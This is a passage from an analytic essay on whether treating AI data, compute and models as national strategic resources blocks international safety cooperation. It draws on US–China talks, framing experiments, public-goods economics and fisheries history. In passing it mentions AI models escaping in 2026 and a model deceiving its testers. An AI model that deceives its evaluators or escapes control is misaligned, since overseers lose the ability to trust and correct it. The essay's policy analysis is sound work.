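Countries with cheap power, large markets or rare equipment would gain the most from these bargains. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that even the United Arab Emirates could not ask for much in return for its data centres, because persuading Washington to allow the chip exports was already difficult. Countries with less to offer might get nothing, and Brookings' rule of granting access in return for contributions would not help them.

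Supporters reply that weaker countries can pool their resources. Brookings' own figures show how difficult this would be. A credible effort would probably cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the EU's tender for large AI data centres is backed by at most €10 billion of public money. European governments also compete over where to put the facilities. Noetra, the Japanese project that Brookings recommends as a starting point, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so it would still be exposed to American controls.

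However, countries may need less bargaining power to cooperate on risks than to gain access. A small country that discovers a dangerous flaw in a model has information that the developer's government should want, and can share it easily. Inequality is a greater obstacle when the weaker country wants something expensive in return or asks the stronger one to slow down.

### Leverage that may work only once

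A country that cuts off power or minerals gives its customers a reason to find other suppliers. Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance warns that a country may be able to use such leverage, or even threaten to use it, only once. Supporters of national control can answer that the leverage lasts longer if no country has to use it, which is one reason to prefer the restraint Brookings recommends to open threats.

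In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht accepts that no economic advantage is permanent and values these positions for the time and resources they provide. If he is right, countries that care about AI risks should use their leverage early to obtain lasting arrangements, such as a right to test models before release. If they used it to obtain another year of access instead, they would have less to bargain with when that year ended.

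### An unreliable supplier

The United States lifted its June order less than three weeks after issuing it. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the US approach volatile and damaging to global safety and governance. The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) pointed out that siding with one superpower does not guarantee a country the best models in a crisis.

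An unreliable supplier also weakens the incentive to keep safety commitments. Suppose that access is worth 10 a year to a country and that its commitments cost 2. Let *q* be its chance of losing access if it keeps them, and *r* its chance if it breaks them. Keeping them is worth 10(1 − *q*) − 2, and breaking them is worth 10(1 − *r*). The country does better to keep them only if:

*r* − *q* > 0.2

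If *r* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.1, the difference is 0.4 and the country keeps its commitments. If Washington often cuts off countries that have done nothing wrong, so that *q* rises to 0.4, the difference falls to 0.1 and the country does better by cheating.

Leicht proposes spreading contracts across several developers and countries so that no single one can cut off all access. This protects access better than safety, because a country with many suppliers has less to fear from losing one, even when it has broken its commitments to that supplier.

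### The states with the most control

If national control makes cooperation possible, countries that gain their own compute, models and safety institutes should share more evidence about risks than similar countries without them. It would count against the view if they did not, or if countries that secured access used their bargaining power only to get lower prices and newer models. The latter is a real possibility, since the Stanford memo found that debates about AI sovereignty have rarely centred on large-scale shared dangers.

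The United States and China have more control over frontier AI than any other states, but their September summit ended without a formal AI agreement, which is a difficulty for this view. Supporters can reasonably reply that control is necessary for cooperation but not sufficient. They would then need another explanation for why the two governments best able to promise limits on frontier AI have promised so little.

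## The view that rivalry matters more than the framing

People who hold the third view think the real problem is distrust. They argue that the United States and China describe AI as a strategic resource, and are reluctant to cooperate, because they fear each other. If so, a government that stopped describing AI this way would behave much as before.

Chatham House argues that competition between the United States and China has brought discussions of global AI governance to a standstill, and its argument does not rely on any particular vocabulary. The United States can regulate its AI companies at home if it wants to, so it has no incentive to constrain them through international agreements. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Kettemann (2026), in *Global AI governance essential in a divided world*, adds that during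 a rivalry people easily come to see cooperation as a concession and transparency as a risk.

Supporters of this view often also claim that even rivals can cooperate if the joint work does not require either to hand over what they are competing for.

### How a symptom can look like a cause

Distrust could make the framing look harmful even if the framing had no effect on whether countries share safety evidence. Suppose that 50 pairs of countries distrust each other and 50 pairs do not, and that only distrust affects whether a pair shares this evidence. In this example, 20% of the distrustful pairs share it, compared with 80% of the others. Suppose also that distrust makes governments more likely to call AI a national resource.

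| Pairs of countries | Number | Number that share evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Distrustful, with resource framing | 40 | 8 |
| Distrustful, without it | 10 | 2 |
| Trusting, with resource framing | 10 | 8 |
| Trusting, without it | 40 | 32 |

Of the 50 pairs that use the framing, 16 (32%) share evidence, compared with 34 (68%) of the 50 that do not. The framing has no effect in this example, but someone who compared only these totals would conclude that it cuts cooperation by about half. Comparing pairs with the same level of trust avoids this mistake.

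Distrust might also lead governments to call AI a strategic resource, and this framing might then lead officials to withhold more than they would have out of distrust alone. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, similarly argues that the story of an "AI race" risks deepening mistrust between the United States and China. Chinese institutions have an interest in criticising a story that Americans use to justify chip controls, but some Americans agree. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America calls it an open secret that attaching the word "China" to a proposal gets it done in Washington.

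Transformer adds that some of the people promoting the race are seeking government contracts or looser regulation. If so, some of the race language comes from lobbying rather than distrust. But lobbyists would have little reason to use it if officials were not already worried about China.

### Four countries and the rivals they perceive

*Generative AI-Making and State-Making* (Wang, 2025) compares the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore, and offers systematic evidence that perceived rivalry drives national AI programmes. Wang builds on the sociologist Charles Tilly's theory that war forced European rulers to centralise power, raise revenue and build administrations, and argues that competition over AI now has a similar effect.

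Wang collected speeches and documents from the highest levels of each government since 2017 to find out how leaders perceived the competition. Wang then rated four capacities that each state has built for AI. Coercive capacity is the power to direct companies and markets, and extractive capacity is the ability to mobilise money, data and other resources. Delivery capacity covers public goods such as research facilities and training, and informational capacity is the ability to gather and analyse the information policymakers need.

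| Country | How leaders perceive the competition | Coercive | Extractive | Delivery | Informational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | China is a dangerous adversary | Very strong | Very strong | Very strong | Strong |
| France | The country may fall behind the US and China, but leaders name no specific competitor | Strong | Strong | Moderate | Strong |
| Singapore | AI is a matter of survival for a small country | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
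| Brazil | Outside pressure is low and the country has no significant rival | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Strong |

Wang concludes that the more sharply leaders perceive a rivalry, the more they invest in state capacity. The order of events in the United States fits this conclusion. The government officially called China a "strategic competitor" in 2017, when American policymakers still saw AI mainly as a promising technology. By 2019, they considered AI crucial to national security. Brazil, which had no such rival, did not officially connect AI with national sovereignty until July 2024.

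The study's design limits what it can show. Wang uses John Stuart Mill's method of agreement, looking for a common cause in cases chosen because they share an outcome but differ in other ways. All four countries strengthened their states, so none of them shows what happens when leaders perceive no competition. The differences in degree are more informative, but the sample is small, and the country with the strongest sense of rivalry also has the most money and the leading AI companies. Wang, who works at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, did not include China.

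Wang's measurements are also partly circular, because the evidence for state capacity includes the same official statements about competition that serve as evidence for perceived rivalry. A government that talks a lot about competition will therefore tend to score highly on both.

More importantly, the study measures state-building, not cooperation, and a country can do both. France's new capacity includes INESIA, an institute founded in 2025 to evaluate AI models, and Singapore's includes AI Verify, a programme for testing AI systems. Other countries' safety institutes can work with bodies like these. Wang also describes a feedback loop in which building AI capacity reinforces leaders' sense that they are competing. If that is right, sovereign AI programmes begin as a response to rivalry but later help sustain it.

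### The Wall Street Game and the Community Game

If words were only a symptom, renaming a situation should not change how people act in it. Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) tested this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. American college students played seven rounds with the same partner. The researchers told some that they were playing the Wall Street Game and others that they were playing the Community Game, but the payoffs were identical.

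MIT Sloan Management Review's *Which Game Are You Playing?* gives rounded figures of about 70% of players cooperating in the Community Game and about 30% in the Wall Street Game. A review of similar experiments in *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023) gives the difference as 34.6 percentage points. Liberman and colleagues also asked people to use the players' reputations to predict their choices, but the predictions did not distinguish those who cooperated from those who defected. In a second experiment, with Israeli pilots, the game's name also mattered far more than the people making the predictions had expected.

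The first experiment had only 48 players, or 24 pairs, and later results are mixed. The review lists a one-round experiment with 448 players in which the Community label raised cooperation by 18.5 points, about half as much as in the first experiment. In another, with 52 players, cooperation was 8.9 points lower with the Community label than with a "Banker" label. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) found that people contributed more to a group when the researchers called the game Wall Street. Experiments that compared a label with a neutral description mostly found no significant difference.

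*Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* also reports a new experiment in which 188 people in Zurich played in groups of four. Each player could put up to 20 points into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. Each point therefore returned only 0.4 points to the player who contributed it, but 1.6 points to the group as a whole. Over ten rounds, people contributed more in the Community Game than in the Wall Street Game, but in a single round the name made no clear difference.

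### Why a name can matter

A name seems to affect cooperation mainly by changing what players expect from each other. Many people want to cooperate if their partner does but do not want to be exploited. Suppose that such a player values mutual cooperation at 4, exploiting a cooperative partner at 3, mutual defection at 2 and being the victim of exploitation at 0. If *p* is the chance that the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 4*p* to the player and defecting is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. The player therefore cooperates only if:

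*p* > 2/3

If the player thinks *p* is 0.6, cooperating is worth 2.4 and defecting 2.6, so the player defects. If a friendlier name raises the estimate to 0.7, cooperating is worth 2.8 and defecting 2.7, so the player cooperates, even though the player's preferences and the payoffs have not changed.

The experiment with 448 players supports this explanation, because the effect of the name disappeared when the second player could see the first player's move before choosing. *Moral labels increase cooperation and costly punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game* (Mieth, Buchner and Bell, 2021) found that labelling the choices "I cooperate" and "I cheat", rather than "A" and "B", increased cooperation only when players faced partners who punished cheating.

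If governments behave at all like these players, describing AI as a national resource should harm cooperation most when they cannot see what their rivals are doing. Reliable ways to check would then make the description matter less. But the comparison is rather loose. Officials deal with the same rival for years, have intelligence agencies, and know what they stand to lose, so they are less likely than students to base their expectations on the name of a game.

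None of these experiments tests the resource framing. The closest is probably one from 1974, described in *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects*, in which people cooperated more when they thought the game represented "international negotiations" than when they thought it represented "economic bargaining". This suggests that commercial language can discourage cooperation, but the result may not apply to national strategic resources, which are a matter of security as well as commerce.

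### Polls about the AI race

Opinion polls from 2026 give some idea of how voters respond to talk of security and rivalry, but they do not test the framing either. In June, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* asked likely American voters about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways. Support ranged from 59% to 78% and was lowest for national-security testing of the most capable models. The institute is an advocacy group, and its questions differed in policy as well as wording, so the poll cannot show that security language lowered support.

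RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that the public broadly shares the White House's view of AI as a race for dominance. Yet Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that most voters in an April 2026 poll preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead over China as a result. Many Americans evidently want to win the race but would risk losing it for safety. However, stricter rules at home are not the same as cooperation with China, and officials, not the public, decide what to share.

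### Cooperation that leaves the asset at home

Rivals have cooperated on technologies they feared. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on methods for verifying limits on nuclear tests. Bucknall and colleagues discuss this and other precedents in their study of which AI safety work rivals could share. They distinguish coordination, in which states pursue a common goal separately, from collaboration, in which they do the work jointly. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU coordinated when they signed a statement at the 2024 Seoul AI summit, while the British and American safety institutes collaborated when they tested a model together.

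The study weighs dangers such as exposed secrets and a strengthened rival in each of four areas of technical work.

| Area | Example | What could go wrong | How rivals could reduce the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Methods for checking how much compute a training run used | Inspectors learn about a data centre's security, or a partner builds in a way to fake compliance | Agree in advance what a check may reveal, and develop the tools in public |
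| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Governments steer the standards towards their own interests | Keep to established knowledge and avoid sensitive topics |
| Infrastructure | Shared software or a joint computing cluster | A partner uses it to build more capable models, or tampers with it | Share general testing software instead of details of national systems |
| Evaluations | Joint tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks | The tests reveal secrets or techniques that improve the rival's models | Test for less sensitive problems, such as false or biased answers |

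Evaluations rank below verification and protocols partly because testers try to find the most a model can do, and their methods can also improve the model. For example, researchers found that telling language models to "think step by step" made them much better at many tasks. A government that shared a new technique like this would help its rival build stronger models as well as test them.

Developing a method of inspection together is much easier than letting inspectors in, so the high ranking for verification is compatible with Chatham House's point that China cannot accept inspections of confidential weights and training processes. Bucknall and colleagues also point to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries may observe each other's territory from the air, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. A similar arrangement for AI might confirm how much compute a data centre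 had used without revealing the model it had trained. The methods are still at an early stage.

The researchers ranked the areas by their own judgement of the dangers. They did not compare how much work in each area would reduce AI risks, and the easiest work might be the least useful. For example, two governments could agree on a definition of an AI incident and then never report one. They would probably learn more about the risks from joint tests of dangerous capabilities, but such tests require more access and reveal more secrets.

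### Official contacts between the United States and China

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022, so contacts since then show what the two governments could agree on while openly competing for compute. Their leaders first discussed AI at a meeting in 2023, according to Bucknall and colleagues. Officials from both countries held talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

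The nuclear agreement is good evidence that rivals can reach an understanding about AI without first settling their dispute over chips. It is weaker evidence that they can do much to reduce the risks, because neither government had to share data, models or compute, and a promise about who decides to launch a missile is very hard for the other side to check.

By early 2026 official cooperation between the United States and China on AI had fallen well behind cooperation between their researchers. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* found that the two governments were not coordinating on regulation, standards or enforcement. Joint research on AI governance had nevertheless intensified. In March, researchers from the Safe AI Forum, an American organisation, met Chinese scholars at Fudan University to compare how their countries regulate frontier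 AI.

Scientists had worked together through earlier tensions too. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety papers, and it has kept that position since. The US government labelled China a strategic competitor that same year. But most American AI safety papers had no foreign co-author, and academics can often publish together without their governments sharing anything.

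Before a visit by President Trump, Xiao, who writes for the same Beijing centre, called AI one of the few remaining areas where the two countries could cooperate meaningfully. Official contact increased in 2026, with the agreement in May to hold safety talks and the American plan in September for an incident line.

These contacts fit the claim that rivals cooperate when they can do so without handing over their assets. A warning about an accident reveals much less than a copy of the model that caused it. But critics of ownership claims would predict the same pattern, since governments that regard models as national assets should also prefer agreements that let them keep control of those models. The record therefore cannot show whether the framing or the rivalry kept the two governments from cooperating further.

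Rivalry alone does not explain the timing, either. The United States and China were rivals in both 2024 and 2026, and the chip controls remained in place, but their willingness to talk changed. The escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 may have made an incident line more attractive, but the decision to hold talks came two months earlier. Individual leaders and their other negotiations probably matter a good deal too, and neither the framing nor the rivalry accounts for these.

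### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The United Nations has created two bodies that require less of governments than joint testing would. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI brings together evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments, with a session in July 2026. A UN advisory body had recommended a panel that would report every year on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks, and on what remains uncertain.

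Bucknall and colleagues consider such reviews one of the easier forms of cooperation because contributors can work from existing research. One precedent is the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, published in May 2024, to which 30 countries contributed, including the United States and China. The main danger is political pressure on the findings.

Chatham House doubts that the UN can do much more than keep countries talking. The UN cannot overrule governments, lacks the technical capacity to keep up with AI, and usually needs consensus, which tends to weaken what its members agree on. The Global Dialogue is a poor test of whether rivals can cooperate, because a government can attend, make a speech and accept a consensus text without sharing any evidence or relaxing any chip controls. If the United States or China gave the scientific panel unpublished test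 results, that would be stronger evidence that they can cooperate.

### Telling cause from symptom

Disputes between allies are useful evidence because distrust should play a smaller part in them. In September 2026, the White House asked to review new American models before British testers did, which is hard to explain by rivalry with Britain. Rivalry with China could still have caused the request indirectly, if fear of losing the AI race has made Washington more possessive towards everyone. One test is whether the US government makes similar demands of its allies over technologies in which it does not fear China.

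Countries that use the language of sovereignty but have no serious rival offer another test. Brazil, for example, began to connect AI with national sovereignty in 2024, partly in response to other countries' strategies. If it went on to share less safety evidence than similar countries that had not adopted such language, distrust would be an unlikely explanation, and the case that the framing itself does harm would be much stronger. If Brazil shared as much as they did, that would suggest that the framing is fairly harmless without a rivalry.

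Researchers could also run an experiment with officials, modelled on GovAI's 2019 survey *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, in which Americans were randomly assigned to read different arguments about an AI arms race with China, including one for heavy investment to stay ahead and one about the risks of racing. The new experiment could ask officials whether they would share a particular safety finding. Half would read that it came from a study of an AI model, and the other half that it came from a study of "a national strategic asset". Some officials would be asked about sharing it with an ally, and others about sharing it with a rival.

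If the officials' answers depended only on the recipient, the framing would look like a symptom of rivalry. If the phrase "national strategic asset" made them less willing to share even with an ally, the framing would be harming cooperation even without rivalry. If it made them less willing only when the recipient was a rival, the framing would be making existing distrust worse.

Such an experiment would miss effects that take years to appear. A government that calls data a national resource may pass a law against sending it abroad, and the law can long outlast the government's reasons for it. If relations between two rivals improved but such a law still prevented their safety institutes from exchanging incident records, the framing would have become a separate obstacle to cooperation, even if rivalry had produced the framing in the first place.

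## Which resources are used up and which can be shared without loss

The three views disagree on four questions:

1. Are data, compute and models similar enough for one policy to suit them all?
2. Does a state that claims to own such a resource go on to withhold it, or to bargain with it?
3. Can a government share what it knows about an AI system's risks without giving away the system?
4. Does resource framing cause governments to refuse cooperation, or does rivalry cause both the framing and the refusals?

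Critics of ownership claims expect states to withhold data, compute and AI models, while supporters of national control expect states to bargain. People who emphasise rivalry doubt that treating these as national resources has much effect, and are the most hopeful that risk information can be separated from the resource itself. But what a state gives up by sharing depends on which resource it shares, so it helps to compare the resources first.

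### Eight goods compared

A good is rival if one party's use leaves less for others, and excludable if others can be kept from using it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each combination: an oil reserve is both, ocean fish are rival but not excludable, a satellite network is excludable but not rival, and a stable climate is neither. For AI, it also matters whether an owner can take back what it has shared, and who loses if it refuses to share.

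| Good | Rival? | Excludable? | Can the owner undo sharing? | Who loses if the owner withholds it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | Yes | Near the coast, if the state enforces its rules | It can end foreign access but not recover the catch | Foreign fleets and their customers |
| Radio frequencies | Yes, where signals would interfere | Yes, through licences | Yes, when a licence ends | People who want to broadcast or connect |
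| Pathogen samples | Barely, because laboratories can grow more | Yes | Not once others have grown their own | Anyone the disease could reach |
| Gene sequences | No | Only before publication | No | Anyone the disease could reach |
| Personal data | No | Partly | Rarely, because deletion is hard to check | Foreign companies and researchers, and people their work would help |
| Chips | Yes | Yes | Easily if rented, hardly if sold | Foreign developers and users |
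| Model weights | No | Until someone leaks or publishes them | No | Foreign users and safety testers |
| Safety findings | No | Only while secret | No | Anyone the AI system could harm, including the owner's citizens |

Whether a good is excludable can depend on law and technology. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett points out that a licence system can make a fishery excludable, although international law does not permit this on the high seas. An AI developer can likewise keep its model weights on its own servers or publish them. Claiming ownership can therefore help make a good excludable, but it cannot make a non-rival good rival. A government can keep a safety finding secret, for example, but sharing it would leave the government just as able to use it.

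A state that keeps computer chips or fish for itself can use them, but a state that conceals a danger gains no such benefit and leaves others unable to protect themselves. Barrett's example is China's secrecy about the SARS outbreak, after which the disease spread around the world within weeks. China had no legal obligation to report SARS, because the international rules at the time required countries to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever.

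Sharing can still use up some kinds of safety work. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that uncontrolled use can degrade a resource even if it is not physically rival. For example, once developers train a model on the questions in a safety test, its answers to them no longer show whether it is safe. Safety institutes can publish their methods and results but have reason to keep the questions secret.

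### Where the comparison with oil holds and where it fails

Chips, like oil, are scarce and excludable. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that a chip can do only so many calculations, so one user's work displaces another's, and that whoever has the chip can cut off a remote user by disconnecting it. Burning oil uses it up, but a data centre can train one model this month and test another the next. A government could lend a foreign safety institute computing time for a joint test and lose only the use of the chips during the test.

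Data and model weights differ from physical resources such as oil because anyone with access can copy them at almost no cost. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* rates compute as highly excludable, but data and trained models as only moderately so. It cites the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method. Once a developer publishes its weights, it cannot stop people from running them, whereas an oil exporter can halt future shipments. A hacker or a disloyal employee can also release the weights without the developer's consent.

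Safety findings also differ from oil in that they can become more valuable when countries share them. Suppose ten governments each know of five AI incidents that the others have not heard about. If they pool their reports, each has 50 instead of five. A common reporting format also becomes more useful as more countries adopt it, which Barrett observes of technical standards in general.

Treating all of these resources like oil therefore leads people to underestimate the risk of sharing model weights and overestimate the loss from sharing safety findings.

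### The sum, the weakest link and the best shot

Whether a state harms itself by hoarding safety knowledge depends partly on how countries' efforts combine. Economists had traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) showed that it can instead equal the smallest contribution (his "weakest link") or the largest (his "best shot"). *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology* describes his classic weakest-link example, an island whose protection from flooding depends on its lowest dyke.

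Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* applies the three rules to countries. According to a review by Anomaly (2009), its examples include slowing climate change, which depends on countries' combined efforts; eradicating polio, which requires every country's effort; and deflecting an asteroid, which one country could do for everyone.

Suppose three countries make safety efforts of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, where 1 is the most a country can do. The table shows the level of safety under each rule, and how that level changes if either the strongest or the weakest country improves.

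| Rule | Efforts of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 | The strongest rises to 1.0 | The weakest rises to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Weakest link | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Best shot | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Evidence about AI incidents comes closest to a sum of contributions, since each report adds to what everyone knows. If a government keeps its own reports secret, there is less shared evidence, but other governments can still use the rest. Blomquist and colleagues also put common standards for assessing safety in this group. Such standards need broad participation, because developers might otherwise move to countries with lighter rules.

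The theft of model weights is a weakest-link risk when several data centres hold copies of the same dangerous model, because a thief needs only the worst-guarded copy. Unsafe development is similar if developers in several countries can build equally dangerous models. A country without dangerous models cannot leak them, just as Monaco and Montenegro, Anomaly notes, emit too little to have much effect on the climate. But the number of possible weak links grows as more developers catch up. In the example, a state that hoards its knowledge of how to protect weights remains exposed at 0.3, however careful it is at home.

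Inventing a safety method is a best-shot effort. Blomquist and colleagues give the example of advances in formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a system meets its specification. If the leading country publishes a method rated 0.9, everyone can use it. If it does not, the others have to use the next-best method, rated 0.8. Hoarding would do much more damage if the next-best method were rated 0.3.

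Addressing many serious risks requires both an invention and its widespread adoption. A private American charity funded the research behind the polio vaccines, but eradicating polio depends on eliminating it in every country, as Barrett's chapter explains. Similarly, one laboratory might invent a safeguard that stops models from helping to design a virus, but people would still be at risk from any capable model without it. A state that keeps the best safeguard to itself may therefore leave its own citizens exposed to models made by less careful developers abroad.

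### Why the weakest contributor may not improve

Hirshleifer found that voluntary contributions fall short by the least under the weakest-link rule, by more under the sum rule, and by the most under the best-shot rule. In a weakest-link case, a country that does less than the others lowers its own protection too, so it cannot rely on their efforts. In a best-shot case, each country can wait for another to do the work. The experiments in Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) strongly confirmed these predictions.

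This is encouraging for AI only if the weakest contributor can afford to improve and wants to. In the campaign against smallpox, for example, Barrett reports that some poor countries lacked the means to eliminate the disease. International assistance came to about $98 million, while eradication was worth about $1.35 billion a year to the world. Despite this return, countries gave little beyond their mandatory contributions, and the campaign nearly failed.

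AI developers may have the money to secure their model weights but not the incentive. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, notes that a developer that slows down to secure its weights puts itself at a competitive disadvantage, while society at large gets the safety benefits. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that fear of falling behind can encourage people to choose unsafe development, even when they face substantial risk themselves. Such choices can also spread as competitors respond to each other.

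The experiment is a simplified version of a race, but it suggests that safety may be most likely to fail at a capable developer that is trying to catch up. Withholding chips from that developer might prevent it from building a dangerous model, or might lead it to take fewer precautions. Withholding a safeguard is harder to defend, unless the safeguard would also help the developer build a stronger model.

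### Can a rival gain from something that sharing does not use up?

Supporters of secrecy can reply that sharing a non-rival good may still give a competing country an advantage. If two countries have the same model weights, both can run the model, but the country that built it has lost its lead, which matters to a government that cares about relative gains.

Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, judge how strategic an asset is by multiplying three factors: how important it is, how far individual companies and military services overlook its wider benefits or risks, and how far nations are rivals for those effects. An asset that scores close to zero on any factor is therefore not very strategic. Basic medical research is important, and companies invest too little in it, but its benefits spread easily to other countries, so it scores low on the third factor.

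The weights of a frontier model can be highly strategic even though sharing them does not use them up, because anyone with a copy gains the model's abilities. A report that a model deceived its testers may be just as important, but a rival that reads it mainly learns what to guard against.

Governments do not always make such distinctions. Ding and Dafoe describe how the United States designated the whole machine-tool industry strategic in 1986 and negotiated limits on imports from Japan and other countries. Many machine tools were standard products that several countries made, and the limits held back new European suppliers who could have reduced American dependence on Japan. A government that labels all AI knowledge strategic could make a similar mistake by restricting safety information, even though its own country would be safer if others used that information.

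The reply is stronger for safety research that also makes models more capable, a problem that Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox". They consider monitoring tools, incident-response plans and shutdown mechanisms easier to separate from capabilities than research that makes models more reliable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise argues that some safety advances offer little competitive advantage, and compares them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share.

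Even a simple warning can help a rival by revealing how far the sender has progressed. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models this problem mathematically for competing laboratories. In the model, the most advanced laboratories withhold warnings more often because they have the most to lose if others speed up. The warnings that laboratories issue without outside rewards still lower the expected risk of accidents. If laboratories are rewarded for reporting, offering the same reward for confidential reports slows the competition because it gives the leaders an alternative to public warnings.

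The model is about laboratories, and a government may care more than a company about who gets ahead. But governments could also limit what a warning reveals. Blomquist and colleagues suggest trusted intermediaries, which could receive the sensitive details and pass on only what others need to protect themselves.

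## Fisheries: what happened when states claimed the sea

For centuries, coastal states usually controlled fishing only within a few nautical miles of the shore, and anyone could fish beyond that. Between 1945 and 1982, governments extended the limit to 200 nautical miles (370 kilometres), partly on the grounds that owners would look after the fish. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a fish caught by one country is no longer available to others, while many countries can use the same safety finding. But states have now owned much of the sea for long enough that we can see when ownership leads to restraint.

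### From open seas to national zones

On 28 September 1945 the United States issued two proclamations about the sea. In one, Truman (1945) claimed the resources of the continental shelf, the shallow seabed near the coast, as "appertaining to the United States". The other, more cautious proclamation, the Office of the Federal Register's *Proclamation 2668* (1945), expressed concern that existing arrangements did not protect coastal fish. Where foreigners already fished, the United States would create conservation zones by agreement with their governments, and the waters would remain high seas (GovInfo, *Policy with respect to coastal fisheries*, 1945). Officials said that Japanese fishing off Alaska had also contributed to the decision, according to the Evening Post's *Oil Under Sea* (1945).

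Chile and Peru went further in 1947, claiming the sea out to 200 nautical miles. In August 1952 they made a joint declaration with Ecuador, four months after Chile proposed permanent sovereignty over natural resources at the UN.

The best-known disputes were the Cod Wars between Iceland and Britain. Iceland, which depended heavily on fish, extended its limit to 12 nautical miles in 1958, 50 in 1972 and 200 in 1975. Each time, Britain sent warships to protect its trawlers. In the 1970s, Icelandic patrol boats cut the trawlers' nets and ships from both sides collided. Britain backed down in 1976, after Iceland broke off diplomatic relations and threatened to close a NATO base. Iceland won against a much stronger ally because it controlled a base that the ally needed, much as supporters of national control over AI would expect.

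The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982), which came into force in November 1994, made the 200-mile limit general law. Within this limit, in what is called the exclusive economic zone, the coastal state has sovereign rights to exploit, conserve and manage natural resources, but other countries' ships may pass through. The coastal state must set a catch limit and prevent overfishing. If a stock lives in several countries' zones, those countries must seek an agreement but do not have to reach one.

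Fleets take more than 90% of the world's marine catch inside these zones. Landlocked countries gained little from the change, and countries without chips or frontier developers might likewise gain little from national ownership of AI.

### The Great Fish War

*The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980) models two countries that fish the same population, each taking account of the other's behaviour. The model explains why a single owner conserves fish and two rivals do not, even if all three care equally about the future.

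Let *x* be this year's stock and *r* the amount left in the sea after fishing. Next year's stock is *r* raised to the power *a*, where *a* is between 0 and 1. Each country values next year's benefits at *b* times this year's. It values a catch of *c* at log *c*, so extra fish matter less to a country that has already caught many.

If a country leaves 1% more fish, next year's stock rises by about *a*%, the following year's by *a*²%, and so on. After discounting, these effects add up to *ab* + (*ab*)² + (*ab*)³ + …, which equals *ab*/(1 − *ab*). The country does best when catching slightly more is worth exactly as much as leaving slightly more:

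1/*c* = [*ab*/(1 − *ab*)] / *r*

With one owner, *r* = *x* − *c*, and the equation implies that the owner leaves *ab* times the stock. With two rivals, each follows the same rule for its own catch, but *r* = *x* − 2*c* because both are fishing. Together they leave only *ab*/(2 − *ab*) of the stock. A country that leaves a fish in the sea gives up the whole fish, but its rival catches part of the benefit.

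*Fish Wars* extends the model to any number of countries. If *n* identical countries compete, together they leave *ab*/[*ab* + *n*(1 − *ab*)] of the fish stock uncaught. The table shows the results for *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.95, including those after the stock stabilises.

| Countries fishing | Share of the stock left each year | Lasting stock, compared with one owner | Lasting total catch, compared with one owner |
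|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 31% | 66% | 86% |
| 6 | 13% | 28% | 46% |

Two rivals end up with a stock about a third smaller than a single owner's. They take a larger share of it each year but catch less fish in total.

Countries that fish the same stock every year can also punish each other for cheating. A working paper also titled *The Great Fish War* (1982) examined whether the threat of retaliation could enforce cooperation, and Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, set out conditions under which such threats lead to the best joint outcome. Suppose the two countries agree to leave 47.5% of the fish and split the catch equally, and any cheating ends the agreement for good. With the numbers above, a country that cheats immediately gains only about a sixth of what it later loses. Cooperation should therefore be fairly easy if each country can see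 what the other catches and both accept the split.

### Did the zones improve fish stocks?

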